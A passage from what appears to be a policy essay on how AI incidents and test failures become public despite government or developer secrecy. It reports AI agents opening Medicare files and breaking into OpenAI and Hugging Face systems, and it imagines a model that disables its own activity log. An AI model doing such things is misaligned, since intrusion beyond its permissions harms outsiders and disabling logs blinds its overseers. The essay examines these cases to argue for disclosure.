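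| An OpenAI agent opened Australian Medicare files | Australia's prime minister | 11 to 17 days after OpenAI told the government | Yes, Australia |
| Grok had security weaknesses that other models lacked | Anonymous sources, through the press | More than a year | Yes, the United States |

No US agency was the first to publish any of these findings. The public still learned about most of them, often within three weeks, so others do publish when the US government does not. Government silence hides the least when an AI system harms or intrudes on an outsider, because the outsider can raise the alarm. Hugging Face did this before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

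When a fault appears only in a test, a government can hide much more by staying silent. The Astra result came from a British body that depends on American companies for access, and the finding about Grok stayed secret for over a year.

These delays probably make disclosure look faster than it is, because a table of published findings leaves out any that are still secret. Six cases are also too few to establish a typical delay. They are good evidence that other sources can publish what a government withholds, but they don't show how often this happens.

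### When the developer also wants silence

Most of these sources depend on companies that have their own reasons to keep quiet, such as protecting sales or avoiding regulation. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, about the July attack, argues that what policymakers and the public learn depends on voluntary disclosure. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat who wants compulsory reporting, told The New York Times that he believed the incident was unprecedented but could not know, because companies don't have to report such incidents.

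A company can't control every source, although the objection is right about access to internal records. GAO didn't ask the developers for permission, and researchers can download and test an open-weight model. OpenAI could not stop Hugging Face from describing an attack on its own servers. Companies and governments also want to hide different things. For example, Anthropic had a commercial reason to publicise how well Mythos could hack, while a government might have preferred to keep that quiet.

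Suppose a developer would conceal half of all serious findings and a government would also conceal half. If their reasons are unrelated, a quarter of the findings will be concealed by both. If the same findings embarrass them both, that share could rise to half. Close ties between governments and AI companies therefore make it more likely that a finding will stay secret, even if neither becomes more secretive overall.

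A finding would be hardest to uncover if both the developer and the government wanted to hide it, and if the model was unreleased and had not yet harmed anyone. Suppose a developer is about to supply a new model to the Pentagon for a classified network. The developer's engineers discover that the model sometimes turns off its own activity log, and government testers confirm it. The developer wants to keep the contract, and the officials don't want to explain a delay.

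GAO can't covertly test a product that isn't on sale. It has a legal right to see many government records, but it would have to know what to ask for, and officials could restrict publication of what it found. METR would need an invitation from the developer, and foreign testers might not have access to the model. State officials would hear about the fault only if it met their law's definition of an incident, and might then keep the report confidential. An engineer or a tester could speak out, but whistleblower law would offer limited protection, and leaking classified information is a crime.

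OpenAI's July incident was partly like this. The agents broke into the company's own infrastructure, and people outside OpenAI might not have noticed if the agents had not also attacked Hugging Face. The outside researchers were not allowed to investigate the break-in, and the public knows about it because OpenAI chose to disclose it. If a government had also known and asked OpenAI to keep quiet, the public would probably have had to wait for a leak, as it did with the Grok review.
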